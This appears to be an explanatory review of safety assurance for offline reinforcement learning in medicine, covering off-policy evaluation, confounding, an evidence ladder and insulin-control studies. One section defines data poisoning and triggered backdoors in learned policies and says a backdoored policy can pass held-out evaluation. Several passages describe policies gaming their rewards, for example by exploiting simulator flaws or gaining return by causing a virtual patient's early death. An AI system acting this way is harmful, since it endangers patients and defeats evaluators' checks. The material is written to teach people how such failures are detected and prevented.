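# Safety assurance of reinforcement learning in medical treatment and hospital operations

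## How treatment policies are learned from records and judged safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for repeated decisions whose consequences appear later. A program chooses an action, receives a score, observes the new situation and chooses again. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the choices that bring the highest total score. Many medical decisions follow this pattern. Doctors treating sepsis (life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection) adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs every few hours. Emergency department staff repeatedly choose which patient to see next. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to both problems, as well as to insulin dosing, mechanical ventilation, chemotherapy and appointment scheduling.

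Safety assurance means gathering evidence that such a program will not harm patients once it advises clinicians or controls a device. So far, most of that evidence comes from the records of patients the program did not treat. How much we can conclude from those records is a statistical question, and a single insulin decision is enough to introduce the terms.

### One insulin decision

A patient in intensive care is on an insulin drip. At 14:00 her blood glucose is 220 mg/dL, above the usual target range of 70 to 180. The *state* is the information the program has at that moment: the glucose reading, the current drip rate, the time of day and the food she has had since the last reading. The *action* is the new drip rate. Her next reading, an hour later, determines the *reward*, a number that grades the result. The designers might give 1 for a reading in range, 0 for a reading above it and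 −5 for a reading below 70, because low glucose can quickly become an emergency.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. Designers usually discount it by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a moderate increase in the drip followed by readings of 190, 160 and 140 gives a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A large increase followed by readings of 150, 90 and 60 gives 1 + 0.9 − 4.05 = −2.15. The large increase gives more reward over the first two hours but much less over all three, which is why the program maximises the return rather than the next reward.

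A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the current state. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) defines it as a probability for each action in each state, written π(a|s), so a policy may favour one dose without always giving it. Clinicians also follow a policy, though an unwritten one. The *behaviour policy*, π_b, is the decision-making that produced the recorded data. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

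The reward needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. With the scores above, one dangerous low cancels out five good readings, so (ignoring discounting) a policy that gained six extra good readings but caused one more low would count as an improvement. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that a large negative reward is no substitute for a hard clinical prohibition, because an optimiser can offset the penalty with gains elsewhere. A policy rewarded for shortening hospital stays may also simply send people home too early.

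### Learning without trying anything

When a program learns a board game by trial and error, its bad moves harm no one. Treating patients by the same method would mean giving a tenfold insulin dose to find out what it does. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) object that such exploration exposes patients to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. Testing a finished policy on live patients poses similar risks, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of the field, calls it rarely feasible. Some low-risk interventions are exceptions, such as a phone app that randomises its messages about exercise each day.

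For drugs and devices, then, researchers use *offline reinforcement learning*: they learn the policy from a fixed dataset and try no actions during training. Each row of the dataset holds a state, the action the clinician took, the reward that followed and the next state. A common family of methods, Q-learning, fits a function so that for every row

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The right-hand side is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm repeats the fit until the Q-values converge, and the learned policy then picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

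The problem arises from taking the maximum over estimated values. A fitted function returns an estimate for every possible dose, including doses that no clinician ever gave to a patient in that state. Where the data are thin, the estimate is an extrapolation. Some extrapolations are too high, and the maximum selects those. A program that can experiment corrects the error by trying the overrated action and getting a poor reward, but a program learning offline has no way to correct it.

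Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that policies learned from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Nearly all of the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm had evidence against treating such patients aggressively but none against leaving them untreated. Later algorithms, such as conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, keep the learned policy closer to what the records contain and are now standard. Zhao concludes that they reduce extrapolation, but that this caution is a statistical property and does not establish clinical safety.

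Even millions of records can contain very little about a rare action in a rare state. A policy that departs from past practice also changes which states come up. If it keeps glucose lower than the nurses did, more patients will be at 75 mg/dL with the insulin drip still running than in the records. This mismatch between the training data and the situations in use is called *distribution shift*, and it grows as the new policy differs more from the old one. A policy that only copies the clinicians is well supported by the data but offers no improvement over their decisions.

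### Estimating what the new policy would have achieved

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do from data that a different policy produced. Three methods recur in the medical literature.

Weighted importance sampling reweights the patients. A patient whose clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done counts for more, and a patient whose clinicians did something else counts for less. For each decision t, take the probability of the recorded action under the new policy and divide it by the probability under the behaviour policy. Multiply these ratios over all of a patient's decisions to get the weight w_i. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' returns G_i:

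$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\rho_t,\qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) gives an equivalent form of weighted importance sampling for episodes of equal length. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) still uses the method on MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one Massachusetts hospital. Dividing by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights gives ordinary importance sampling, which is unbiased, but its estimates vary so widely that they can be useless for long episodes. The weighted version reduces this variation but introduces some bias.

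An example with three invented patients shows the arithmetic. Each patient had two decisions, and the clinicians took each recorded action with probability 0.5. The return is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| Patient | New policy's probabilities for the recorded actions | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 | Survived |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | Died |
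| C | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Survived |

The weights sum to 3.64 and the survivors hold 3.28 of that, so the estimated survival under the new policy is 3.28 / 3.64 = 0.90. Under the clinicians it was two out of three. The new policy seems to save lives. (Ordinary importance sampling divides 3.28 by three patients and gets a survival rate of 109 per cent.)

But patient A supplies nearly all of the estimate. The *effective sample size* puts a figure on this. It is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the reweighted ones:

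$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{3.64^2}{3.24^2+0.36^2+0.04^2}\approx 1.25.$$

Three patients have shrunk to one and a quarter. Had A died, the same formula would have put survival at 0.01.

The problem is worse in real cases, because the ratios multiply over many more decisions. With 13 decisions instead of two, a patient like A would have a weight of about 2,080. Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018 that, of 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. They called this count the effective sample size, though it is a more generous measure than the formula above. Those 25 patients were also atypical. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 for all patients, because clinicians make fewer decisions in a short stay and so have fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even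 under a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

Newer studies have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for a neural-network policy on 500 held-out patients, because one patient had a weight of 499.9 when the average is 1. A policy that acted at random also had an effective sample size of 1.0. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients with just two decisions each, and the effective share was 0.21 per cent, or about 94 people. Long episodes can't explain that result. Clinicians chose some of the six treatments 35 times as often as others, and a policy that prefers a rare treatment matches the care given to few patients in the registry.

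The doubly robust estimator tries to rescue the situation with a model. Somebody first fits an estimate Q̂ of the return to expect from each action, and V̂, its average over the new policy's actions. The estimator works backwards from the last decision, starting from zero after the end of the episode:

$$\hat V^{\mathrm{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left(r_t+\gamma\,\hat V^{\mathrm{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

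At each step, it corrects the model's prediction by the model's error on the real patient, multiplied by the importance ratio. Suppose a crude model, fitted on other patients, predicts a two-thirds chance of survival whatever the state and action. Without discounting, A then contributes 2/3 + 3.24 × 1/3 = 1.75, B contributes 0.43 and C contributes 0.68. The average is 0.95, which is within the possible range for a survival rate. With a better model, A's large weight would multiply a smaller error.

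Jiang and Li prove that the estimator is unbiased when the behaviour probabilities are known and the evaluation data were not used to fit the policy or the model. If both the probabilities and the model are estimated, the estimator is still accurate with plenty of data as long as one of the two is correct, which is why it is called doubly robust. It removes the noise from which actions the clinicians happened to take, but not the noise in how patients fare. It can also overestimate a policy's value if the model does. In the 2018 sepsis study, the fitted model valued the learned policy at about 70, although the value would have been only about 50 if every patient had survived with the usual length of stay. The learned policy scored higher than the clinicians on the weighted doubly robust estimate, but not on an estimate made from the same records without the model.

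*Fitted Q-evaluation* drops the weights altogether and relies on a model alone. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), by Le, Voloshin and Yue, introduced it. Starting from Q₀ = 0, each round fits a new function to the old one:

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_Q\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\left(r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)^2.$$

After one round the function predicts the next reward, after two rounds the next two rewards, and so on towards the full return. The method then estimates the new policy's value by averaging the predicted return over the patients' starting states, using the actions the new policy would choose there. It differs from Q-learning in using the new policy's choices instead of the maximum over actions. Frost and colleagues use a version in which the discount depends on the time between decisions.

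Removing the maximum makes a large difference to the estimate. Some medical studies skip the separate evaluation and estimate the policy's value from the same Q-function that trained it. Across roughly 450 training runs, Rhee found that this gave values 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did. The methods can also be combined, as in *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care that uses fitted Q-evaluation to fit the models for a doubly robust estimate.

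An effective sample size of 1.0 does not by itself invalidate a fitted Q-evaluation, which uses every row of the data to fit its function. The sepsis preprint with the 499.9 weight makes this distinction. I still would not call the fitted estimate safer, because where the new policy chooses actions that the records lack, importance weights visibly collapse, while a fitted function keeps returning smooth, plausible values.

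### What all three methods take for granted

All of these formulas rely on two assumptions. The first is coverage, which means that in any state where the new policy might take an action, clinicians must sometimes have taken that action too, so π(a|s) > 0 only where π_b(a|s) > 0. Analysts can roughly check this by counting. The second is that there is no *hidden confounding*, which is bias from an unrecorded factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Analysts cannot detect this bias by counting.

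A hypothetical ward shows how this failure can go unnoticed. Two hundred patients have identical recorded states, but half of them have stopped eating, which nobody records. The nurses see the untouched trays, so they give a high insulin dose to 80 of the 100 who eat and only 20 of the 100 who don't. The high dose causes dangerously low glucose in 5 per cent of those who eat and 40 per cent of those who don't, so the records show it in 12 of the 100 patients given that dose. A policy that gives everybody the high dose would cause it in 45 of the 200, or 22.5 per cent. All three estimators return 12 per cent, which is too low by almost half, even though coverage is perfect and the effective sample size is an adequate 100.

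Gottesman and colleagues state that no statistical quantity can verify that the data include every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to argue that they do. Compressing the record can also discard a confounder that the hospital recorded. When Gottesman's team sorted the sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state, repeating the clustering from different random starts gave policies that agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. In another test, a policy of never treating anyone appeared to beat all the others, because the only patients whose care matched it were those whom doctors had seen no need to treat.

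Agreement between estimators is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they can all be wrong together. For example, Rhee's stroke study used a registry from 20 South Korean hospitals to learn which blood-thinning drugs to give, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. Fitted Q-evaluation showed a small gain over the physicians (+0.0069, p = 0.048), and adding a penalty for early deterioration raised it to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a standard sensitivity check, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the gain away. Rhee then subtracted from the outcome whatever a model could predict from the patient's condition before treatment, and did the same for early deterioration. The gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

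Rhee's plausible explanation is that the original reward measured how ill patients were on arrival as well as how well treatment worked. The finding is worrying whatever the explanation, because subtracting a quantity fixed before treatment cannot change the true difference between two given policies. A gain that depends on whether it is subtracted therefore looks like an estimation error. However, the revised reward also dropped separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which may account for some of the fall.

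### The evidence ladder

Off-policy evaluation addresses one of several questions. Zhao's review, published in September 2026, arranges these questions in six ordered levels that can be used to assess individual systems.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Clinicians' review of the states, actions and rewards |
| 2. Identification | Can the old records support the comparison at all? | Checks of coverage, confounding, missing data and changes over time |
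| 3. Estimation | Is the new policy likely to do better? | Several off-policy estimators, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, altered assumptions, shifted conditions, worst cases |
| 5. Prospective study | Does it help in real work? | Silent trials, randomised studies, controlled introduction |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, response to drift, repeated audit |

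The higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. Even a well-run trial would test the wrong thing if the policy's reward were badly chosen. In a silent trial, the program runs on live patients' data but its advice does not affect anyone's care. This tests the data feed and the recommendations at little risk, but not what clinicians do with the advice. They may follow, alter or ignore it, so the treatment a patient receives depends on both the program and the clinician. Simulated patients have no row of their own. Zhao treats replay and simulation as early steps towards prospective study, and a simulator can also be used for stress tests if its patients respond as real ones do.

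The level of evaluation a system needs depends on what it controls. A system that gives intravenous drugs needs more than one that sends advisory messages, because a dose is harder to take back than a message. Zhao asks researchers to report the highest level their study reached, its effective sample size, and the share of decisions that lack reliable support in the data.

Most studies in the field rank low by that standard. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five used only retrospective evaluation. Two used a simulator, both for insulin in type 1 diabetes. Three ran prospective trials in humans: one of insulin for type 2 diabetes, one of electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and one of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

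The 50 studies are a selection of relevant papers, so the 90 per cent figure suggests a common practice but does not measure its rate across the field. The selection also leaves out systems that learn while in use, such as exercise apps, where randomised studies are more common. Of the 50 studies, 36 list some edition of MIMIC, the Massachusetts database, among their datasets. Any peculiarity in how the hospital behind it treats patients or keeps records, and any error in the files, can therefore affect a large part of the literature at once.

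### Accidents and tampering

The records discussed so far have been accurate, though incomplete or misleading. Records can also be wrong, and the policy can receive wrong information later. Four cases need separate names because different people cause them and different checks would catch them.

An *accidental error* is an unintended mistake, such as a nurse entering a glucose reading under the wrong time. A *false input during use* is a deliberately altered reading that causes a trained policy to err without changing the policy itself. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate alteration of data that developers use to train or evaluate a model. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present.

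Researchers have published attacks that use false readings, altered data and planted triggers. Off-policy evaluation has no built-in defence against them because its formulas assume that the recorded states, actions and rewards are true. When a few patients carry most of the weight, changing one record can greatly change the estimate. In the three-patient example, changing one recorded outcome moves the estimated survival from 0.90 to 0.01. A large effective sample size reduces the influence of any single record, but it cannot show whether the records are genuine. A backdoored policy may also score well on held-out records, because it can behave like a sound policy when the trigger is absent.

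Zhao's review lists data corruption among the conditions for stress tests, along with changed rewards, unmeasured confounding and capacity limits. The list does not distinguish accidental from deliberate corruption.

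## Offline insulin control for type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so patients have to replace the hormone for the rest of their lives. Many now wear a device that does part of this automatically. The devices store a glucose reading and an insulin dose every few minutes, so offline reinforcement learning has much denser records to work with than it would from a hospital ward. Researchers also rely heavily on a well-known simulator to test the resulting policies. An insulin policy for type 2 diabetes has reached a trial in patients, but work on type 1 still mostly uses virtual patients and old records.

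### Sensor, controller and pump

A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin every few minutes. A control algorithm uses the readings to set an insulin rate, and a pump delivers the insulin. Most commercial systems are hybrid closed loops, in which the algorithm adjusts only the steady background flow, called basal insulin. For meals, the patient enters the carbohydrates and a simple calculator works out a larger one-off dose, called a bolus.

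Insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly, and estimates of the delay differ. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, put the peak action of rapid insulin at 90 to 120 minutes. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, put its largest effect on glucose at about 30 minutes and allow for effects from meals and boluses lasting up to about eight hours. On either estimate, several more glucose readings arrive before a dose has its full effect. A controller that keeps adding insulin while those readings stay high will stack up doses that all act later.

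To limit stacking, designers track *insulin on board*, an estimate of the insulin delivered by the pump that has not yet acted. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) models each dose as declining linearly to zero over four hours, so 6 units given two hours ago count as 3.

Stacking is dangerous because a pump that holds only insulin cannot raise glucose. It can only stop delivering insulin and wait for glucose to rise, or the patient can eat sugar. High glucose does most of its damage over years, to small blood vessels, but low glucose can harm someone the same night. Doctors treat glucose below 54 mg/dL as severe, and glucose below 40 mg/dL threatens life through its effects on the heart and brain. Clinical targets therefore limit time at low glucose as well as high. Most adults should spend more than 70 per cent of the time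 between 70 and 180 mg/dL (*time in range*), less than 4 per cent below 70 and less than 1 per cent below 54.

The reward in most of these studies has the same asymmetry. It is the negative of the Magni risk function, a clinical score for a glucose reading g:

$$\text{risk}(g)=10\left(3.5506\left((\ln g)^{0.8353}-3.7932\right)\right)^2.$$

The risk score is close to zero around 140 mg/dL. It is about 18 at 250 mg/dL and about 56 at 50 mg/dL, even though 50 is closer to 140.

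### The UVA/Padova simulator

The UVA/Padova simulator uses equations to model how glucose and insulin move through a virtual patient's body after meals and insulin doses. Most reinforcement learning studies use a group of 30 virtual patients (10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults), each with a different response to insulin. The simulator also models the insulin pump and the glucose sensor, including the sensor's noise.

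Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts tests in the simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of glucose controllers. Papers often shorten this to "FDA-approved simulator", which is easy to misread as approval of any controller that does well in it. Much academic work also uses Simglucose, an open-source implementation, which the FDA's acceptance of the original does not necessarily cover.

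The equations cover meals and insulin but leave out exercise, stress and illness, all of which change how much insulin a person needs. Beolet's team also cite doubts about how the simulator models low glucose, the region that matters most for safety. They point out that some controllers reach near-perfect results on it, which no device achieves in daily life. A policy that learns by trial and error on a simulator is free to exploit such flaws. (Frost and colleagues use the same simulator for a different purpose, to study how the timing of records affects a learned policy.)

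Learning by trial and error also takes a lot of data. Emerson, Guy and McConville cite two earlier systems that needed 1,530 and 7,000 days of simulated data, or about 4 and 19 years, to learn a personal dosing policy.

### Three algorithms that stay near the recorded doses

A policy that learns from existing records avoids trial and error during training, but it needs protection against overestimating the benefit of some doses. Three algorithms recur in the insulin literature, and each constrains a different part of the learning process.

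*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) restricts the list of doses that the policy may consider. It first trains a generator, G, to imitate the recorded doses in each state. To choose a dose, it draws several candidates a_i from the generator, shifts each by a small learned amount ξ, which cannot exceed a limit Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)}Q\big(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big),\qquad a_i\sim G(s),\quad |\xi|\le\Phi.$$

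If patients in a given state received between 0.8 and 1.2 units an hour in the training data, BCQ's generator will almost never propose 5, however high the Q-value of that dose. BCQ also trains two Q-functions and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, which reduces the estimated value of doses on which they disagree.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) lets the policy consider any dose but lowers the values of unfamiliar ones. It adds a penalty to the usual fitting error:

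$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\mathrm{rec}})\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q(s,a_{\mathrm{rec}})-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here a_rec is the recorded dose, y is the ordinary Q-learning target and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the largest Q-value in the state. Suppose there are two possible doses, and the recorded one has a value of 5. The first bracket is about 4.02 if the other dose has a value of 9, and about 0.13 if it has a value of 3. Training therefore lowers the estimated value of any unrecorded dose that appears better than the recorded one, unless the data support the higher value.

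TD3+BC changes the objective of the policy itself. TD3 is an algorithm for continuous actions that trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate, and BC stands for behavioural cloning, or imitation. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a_{\mathrm{rec}})^2\big].$$

The second term penalizes the squared distance between the policy's dose and the recorded one. If the recorded rate is 1 unit an hour and the Q-value rises by 0.4 for each extra unit, the rate that maximizes the objective is 1 + 0.2λ, which is 1.2 for λ = 1 and 2.0 for λ = 5. A larger λ gives more weight to the estimated benefit and less to imitation.

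None of the three formulas contains a maximum dose or a minimum glucose level. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) criticises most learned controllers for maximising average performance without explicitly preventing overdoses or stacked corrections. Model predictive control, a conventional method that plans doses with an explicit model of the patient, lets engineers write dose and glucose limits into the calculation. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* gives this as a reason for the method's wide use.

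### Results on 30 virtual patients

In 2022, Emerson, Guy and McConville compared the three algorithms on the simulator. They first ran a conventional controller on each virtual patient for 208 simulated days, with random variation in the doses and a 10 per cent error in the carbohydrate estimates to vary the records. They then trained a separate policy on each patient's records and tested it over ten simulated days, repeating the process with different random seeds.

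The conventional controller, which also served as the baseline, was a PID controller that the team tuned to each patient. It sets the dose from the current gap between glucose and its target, the accumulated past gap, and the rate of change. Several commercial pumps use this design.

TD3+BC raised time in range from 61.6 to 65.3 per cent (p < 0.001), or about 53 minutes a day, and reduced time below 70 mg/dL from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. In children, time in range rose from 54.2 to 60.1 per cent and time below range fell from 1.7 to 0.3 per cent. Adolescents' time in range rose by only 1.4 percentage points. An online algorithm, which had learned by trial and error on the simulator, achieved 34.9 per cent time in range. In 13.3 per cent of its test runs, glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, which in effect means the simulated patient died.

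The PID baseline was at a disadvantage, though, because the learned policy's state included an estimate of the carbohydrates still being digested, an input the PID formula lacks. Emerson and colleagues concede that this may explain part of the gain.

They also tested TD3+BC under six kinds of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Result for TD3+BC |
|---|---|
| Less training data | As good as the PID controller or better from about 100 days of records; poor time in range with about 20 days |
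| Records from a badly tuned controller | 3.9 points more time in range and 4.7 points less time below range than that controller, but 13.2 points less and 8.1 points more than with the best records |
| Sensor gaps of up to 30 minutes, once or twice a day | Time in range fell by 7.3 points but stayed at least 2.8 above PID |
| Carbohydrates overestimated by 40 per cent | 0.6 points less time below range than PID |
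| Irregular mealtimes | At least 3.7 points more time in range than PID |
| False low readings from pressure on the sensor | At least 5.9 points more time in range than PID |

When a reading was missing, the software filled in the target glucose value to keep the PID controller from giving a large dose blindly. The learned policy could not distinguish a missing reading from a perfect one, and the team suspect that this caused the loss of performance. In the carbohydrate test, time in range rose for both controllers as the errors grew, because patients had more insulin in their bodies and their glucose peaked lower after meals. Judged by time in range alone, the overdosing would have looked like an improvement, even though patients were also more likely to have low glucose.

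The false lows were mild, at most 30 mg/dL for half an hour, and a deliberate attack on the sensor could be more severe. Emerson and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee what the policy will do in a given situation, and they recommend separate safeguards to catch harmful doses. The journal version, *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control* (2023), reports the same main numerical results.

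### Real records and a simulated test

In 2023, Beolet's team at Diabeloop, a French company that makes a closed-loop insulin system, trained BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC on 6.9 million steps of data from 100 of the system's users. The data include illness, exercise and irregular mealtimes, which the simulator lacks. The insulin doses also vary more than they would under the device's algorithm alone, because users sometimes overrode its boluses or changed its settings.

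A standard calculator set the insulin for announced meals, and the learned policy could set only the remaining insulin, between 0 and 10 units an hour. Separate software stopped all insulin if a straight line through recent readings predicted low glucose within the next hour. This software is a *run-time filter*, a check that blocks or changes a policy's action before it takes effect.

They returned to a simulator for the main comparison, and they describe success there as necessary but not sufficient. The table lists their results beside those of 2022, giving the percentage of time in range first and the percentage of time below 70 mg/dL second.

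| Controller | Emerson and colleagues, simulated records | Beolet and colleagues, real records |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 61.6 / 0.4 | 69.9 / 3.6 |
| BCQ | 65.8 / 1.0 | 70.4 / 3.9 |
| CQL | 56.2 / 0.1 | 57.8 / 9.9 |
| TD3+BC | 65.3 / 0.2 | 74.4 / 2.7 |

TD3+BC increased time in range by 4.5 percentage points compared with the existing controller. The paper's conclusion gives the increase as 7 points, which does not match its results. Glucose also became more variable. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose from 33.6 to 36.9 per cent, above the paper's target of 36.

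CQL caused the least low glucose of any algorithm in the 2022 results and by far the most in the 2023 results, even with the filter running. The "conservative" in its name describes its value estimates, not its doses. It can still give too much insulin if the recorded doses are large or if it undervalues the option of giving less.

The simulator also does not match the real records, in which people spent 1.3 per cent of their time below 70 mg/dL. On the simulator, the existing controller produced 3.6 per cent. Some gap is expected, because the two groups are different people and real users can eat when they feel shaky. But the gap is more than twice the 0.9-point improvement that TD3+BC achieved on the simulator.

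For a second experiment the team dropped the simulator and adapted the policy to 25 further users, with fitted Q-evaluation as the judge. They changed the reward so that the estimate would mean something to a doctor. If a reading in range scores 1 and any other reading scores 0, then

$$Q(s,a)\approx\frac{\text{time in range}}{1-\gamma},$$

and with γ = 0.99 a predicted return of 70 corresponds to 70 per cent of time in range. They used the first quarter of each user's records to adapt the policy and later quarters to fit and check the estimates. Average time in range rose by an estimated 1 point, and the worst-served user went from 38 to 50 per cent.

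The effect on low glucose is less clear, because Beolet and colleagues write that time below range "increases by 1 %" but also that every metric improved on average. A decrease seems more likely, since time above range did not change and the three shares should add up to 100. However, each share came from a separately fitted model, so the estimates may not add up. They also switched off the meal calculator and the low-glucose filter for this experiment. They acknowledge that fitted Q-evaluation can be inaccurate in absolute terms and is more reliable for ranking policies. The study used real people's data twice, but no patient received a dose from the new policy.

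### Preferences, and the work of 2026

People with diabetes often know things that a sensor does not measure, such as when lunch will be. In 2025, Emerson, James and colleagues built PAINT, a system that uses this knowledge. The patient draws a line under a chart of past glucose, high where the device did what they wanted and low where it did not. A neural network learns to predict the line, and its predictions become the reward for a second round of training.

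In that second round, PAINT changes the cloning term of TD3+BC so that it pulls the policy towards a "verifiably safe" policy instead of the recorded doses. The patient can use a slider to set λ, the weight of their preference. "Verifiably" is an overstatement, because the safe policy is TD3+BC trained on the Magni risk function, with no proof or independent test of its safety.

The team tested PAINT on three simulated patients and used formulas to generate the drawings that would normally express patients' preferences. In one test, the drawings were meant to increase insulin in the two hours before a regular meal. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2 to 44.2 per cent, but the policy gave most of the extra insulin after the meal instead of before it. The researchers think that the records varied too little before meals for the policy to learn what an earlier dose would do. Tying a policy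 closely to past doses makes it less responsive to all instructions, including harmful ones.

The newest studies have not brought the field much closer to use in patients. In June 2026, Taku and colleagues published a Q-learning system trained in a simulation built from eight weeks of records from 12 people. It kept glucose in range 64.06 per cent of the time, against 62.10 per cent for a model that forecasts glucose but doesn't choose doses, so the difference is weak evidence about treatment. Training lasted only ten episodes, and the researchers acknowledge that the system had not fully converged. Their abstract gives a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL, but the body of the paper presents that figure as one simulated reading at noon. A true mean of 80 would leave little margin above 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycaemia.

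*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review of algorithms that need no meal announcements, includes a reinforcement learning system tested on virtual patients. Removing announcements would spare patients a daily chore, but the controller would lose its earliest warning that glucose is about to rise.

### Changing the policy only after a safety test

All of these studies train a policy first and then look at how safe it seems. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed to build the safety check into the learning algorithm. The same framework and insulin example appeared in the journal *Science* in 2019. The user names a harm and a tolerable error rate δ, and the designer has to supply an algorithm that satisfies

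$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

D is the recorded data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g is the expected harm under that policy minus that under the current one. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return a policy more harmful than the current one for at most one in 20 datasets. This approach is an example of *high-confidence policy improvement*.

In the insulin example, the policy sets the dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal, each record covers one day, and the harm is the amount of low glucose. The algorithm looks for a policy with a higher return. Before outputting that policy, it uses a statistical tool such as Student's t-test or Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an upper bound on how much more low glucose the policy would cause than the current one. If the bound is above zero, the patient keeps the current policy.

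Invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a candidate policy appears to cut time below range by 1 percentage point a day, and the daily estimates have a standard deviation of 6 points. With 30 days of data, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound from a t-test is

$$-1+1.70\times\frac{6}{\sqrt{30}}\approx+0.86,$$

so an increase in low glucose is still plausible and nothing changes. With 120 days the bound is −0.09, and the new policy passes. The estimated benefit is the same in both cases.

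Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials on a metabolic simulator. A standard algorithm changed the policy every time and often increased low glucose. Their own algorithm never returned a policy that did so, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data. The standard algorithm's reward penalised low glucose, so the comparison shows that penalising a harm does not prevent it when an algorithm acts on too little evidence.

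The guarantee applies to an average over days, so a policy could pass despite one terrible night if many others were slightly better. Because the records come from the current policy, the bound depends on off-policy evaluation and its assumptions. The t-test is also approximate, because it assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed and the days are independent. The test can cover only harms that someone has thought to specify, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge.

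Later insulin work has not made this kind of test routine. Emerson, Guy and McConville calculated p-values in 2022 to compare algorithms after the simulations had finished. These p-values cover 30 virtual patients as a group, so they cannot be used to decide whether a particular patient should get a new policy.

### Higher scores and sicker patients

In the simulator, a badly chosen reward could encourage a policy to kill the virtual patient. Every reward based on the Magni risk function is zero or negative, and a simulation ends when glucose leaves the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, so a policy could improve its total by causing an early death and avoiding all later losses. Emerson, Guy and McConville prevented this with a penalty of 100,000 points for leaving the range. By comparison, TD3+BC loses about 38,000 points in an ordinary ten-day test.

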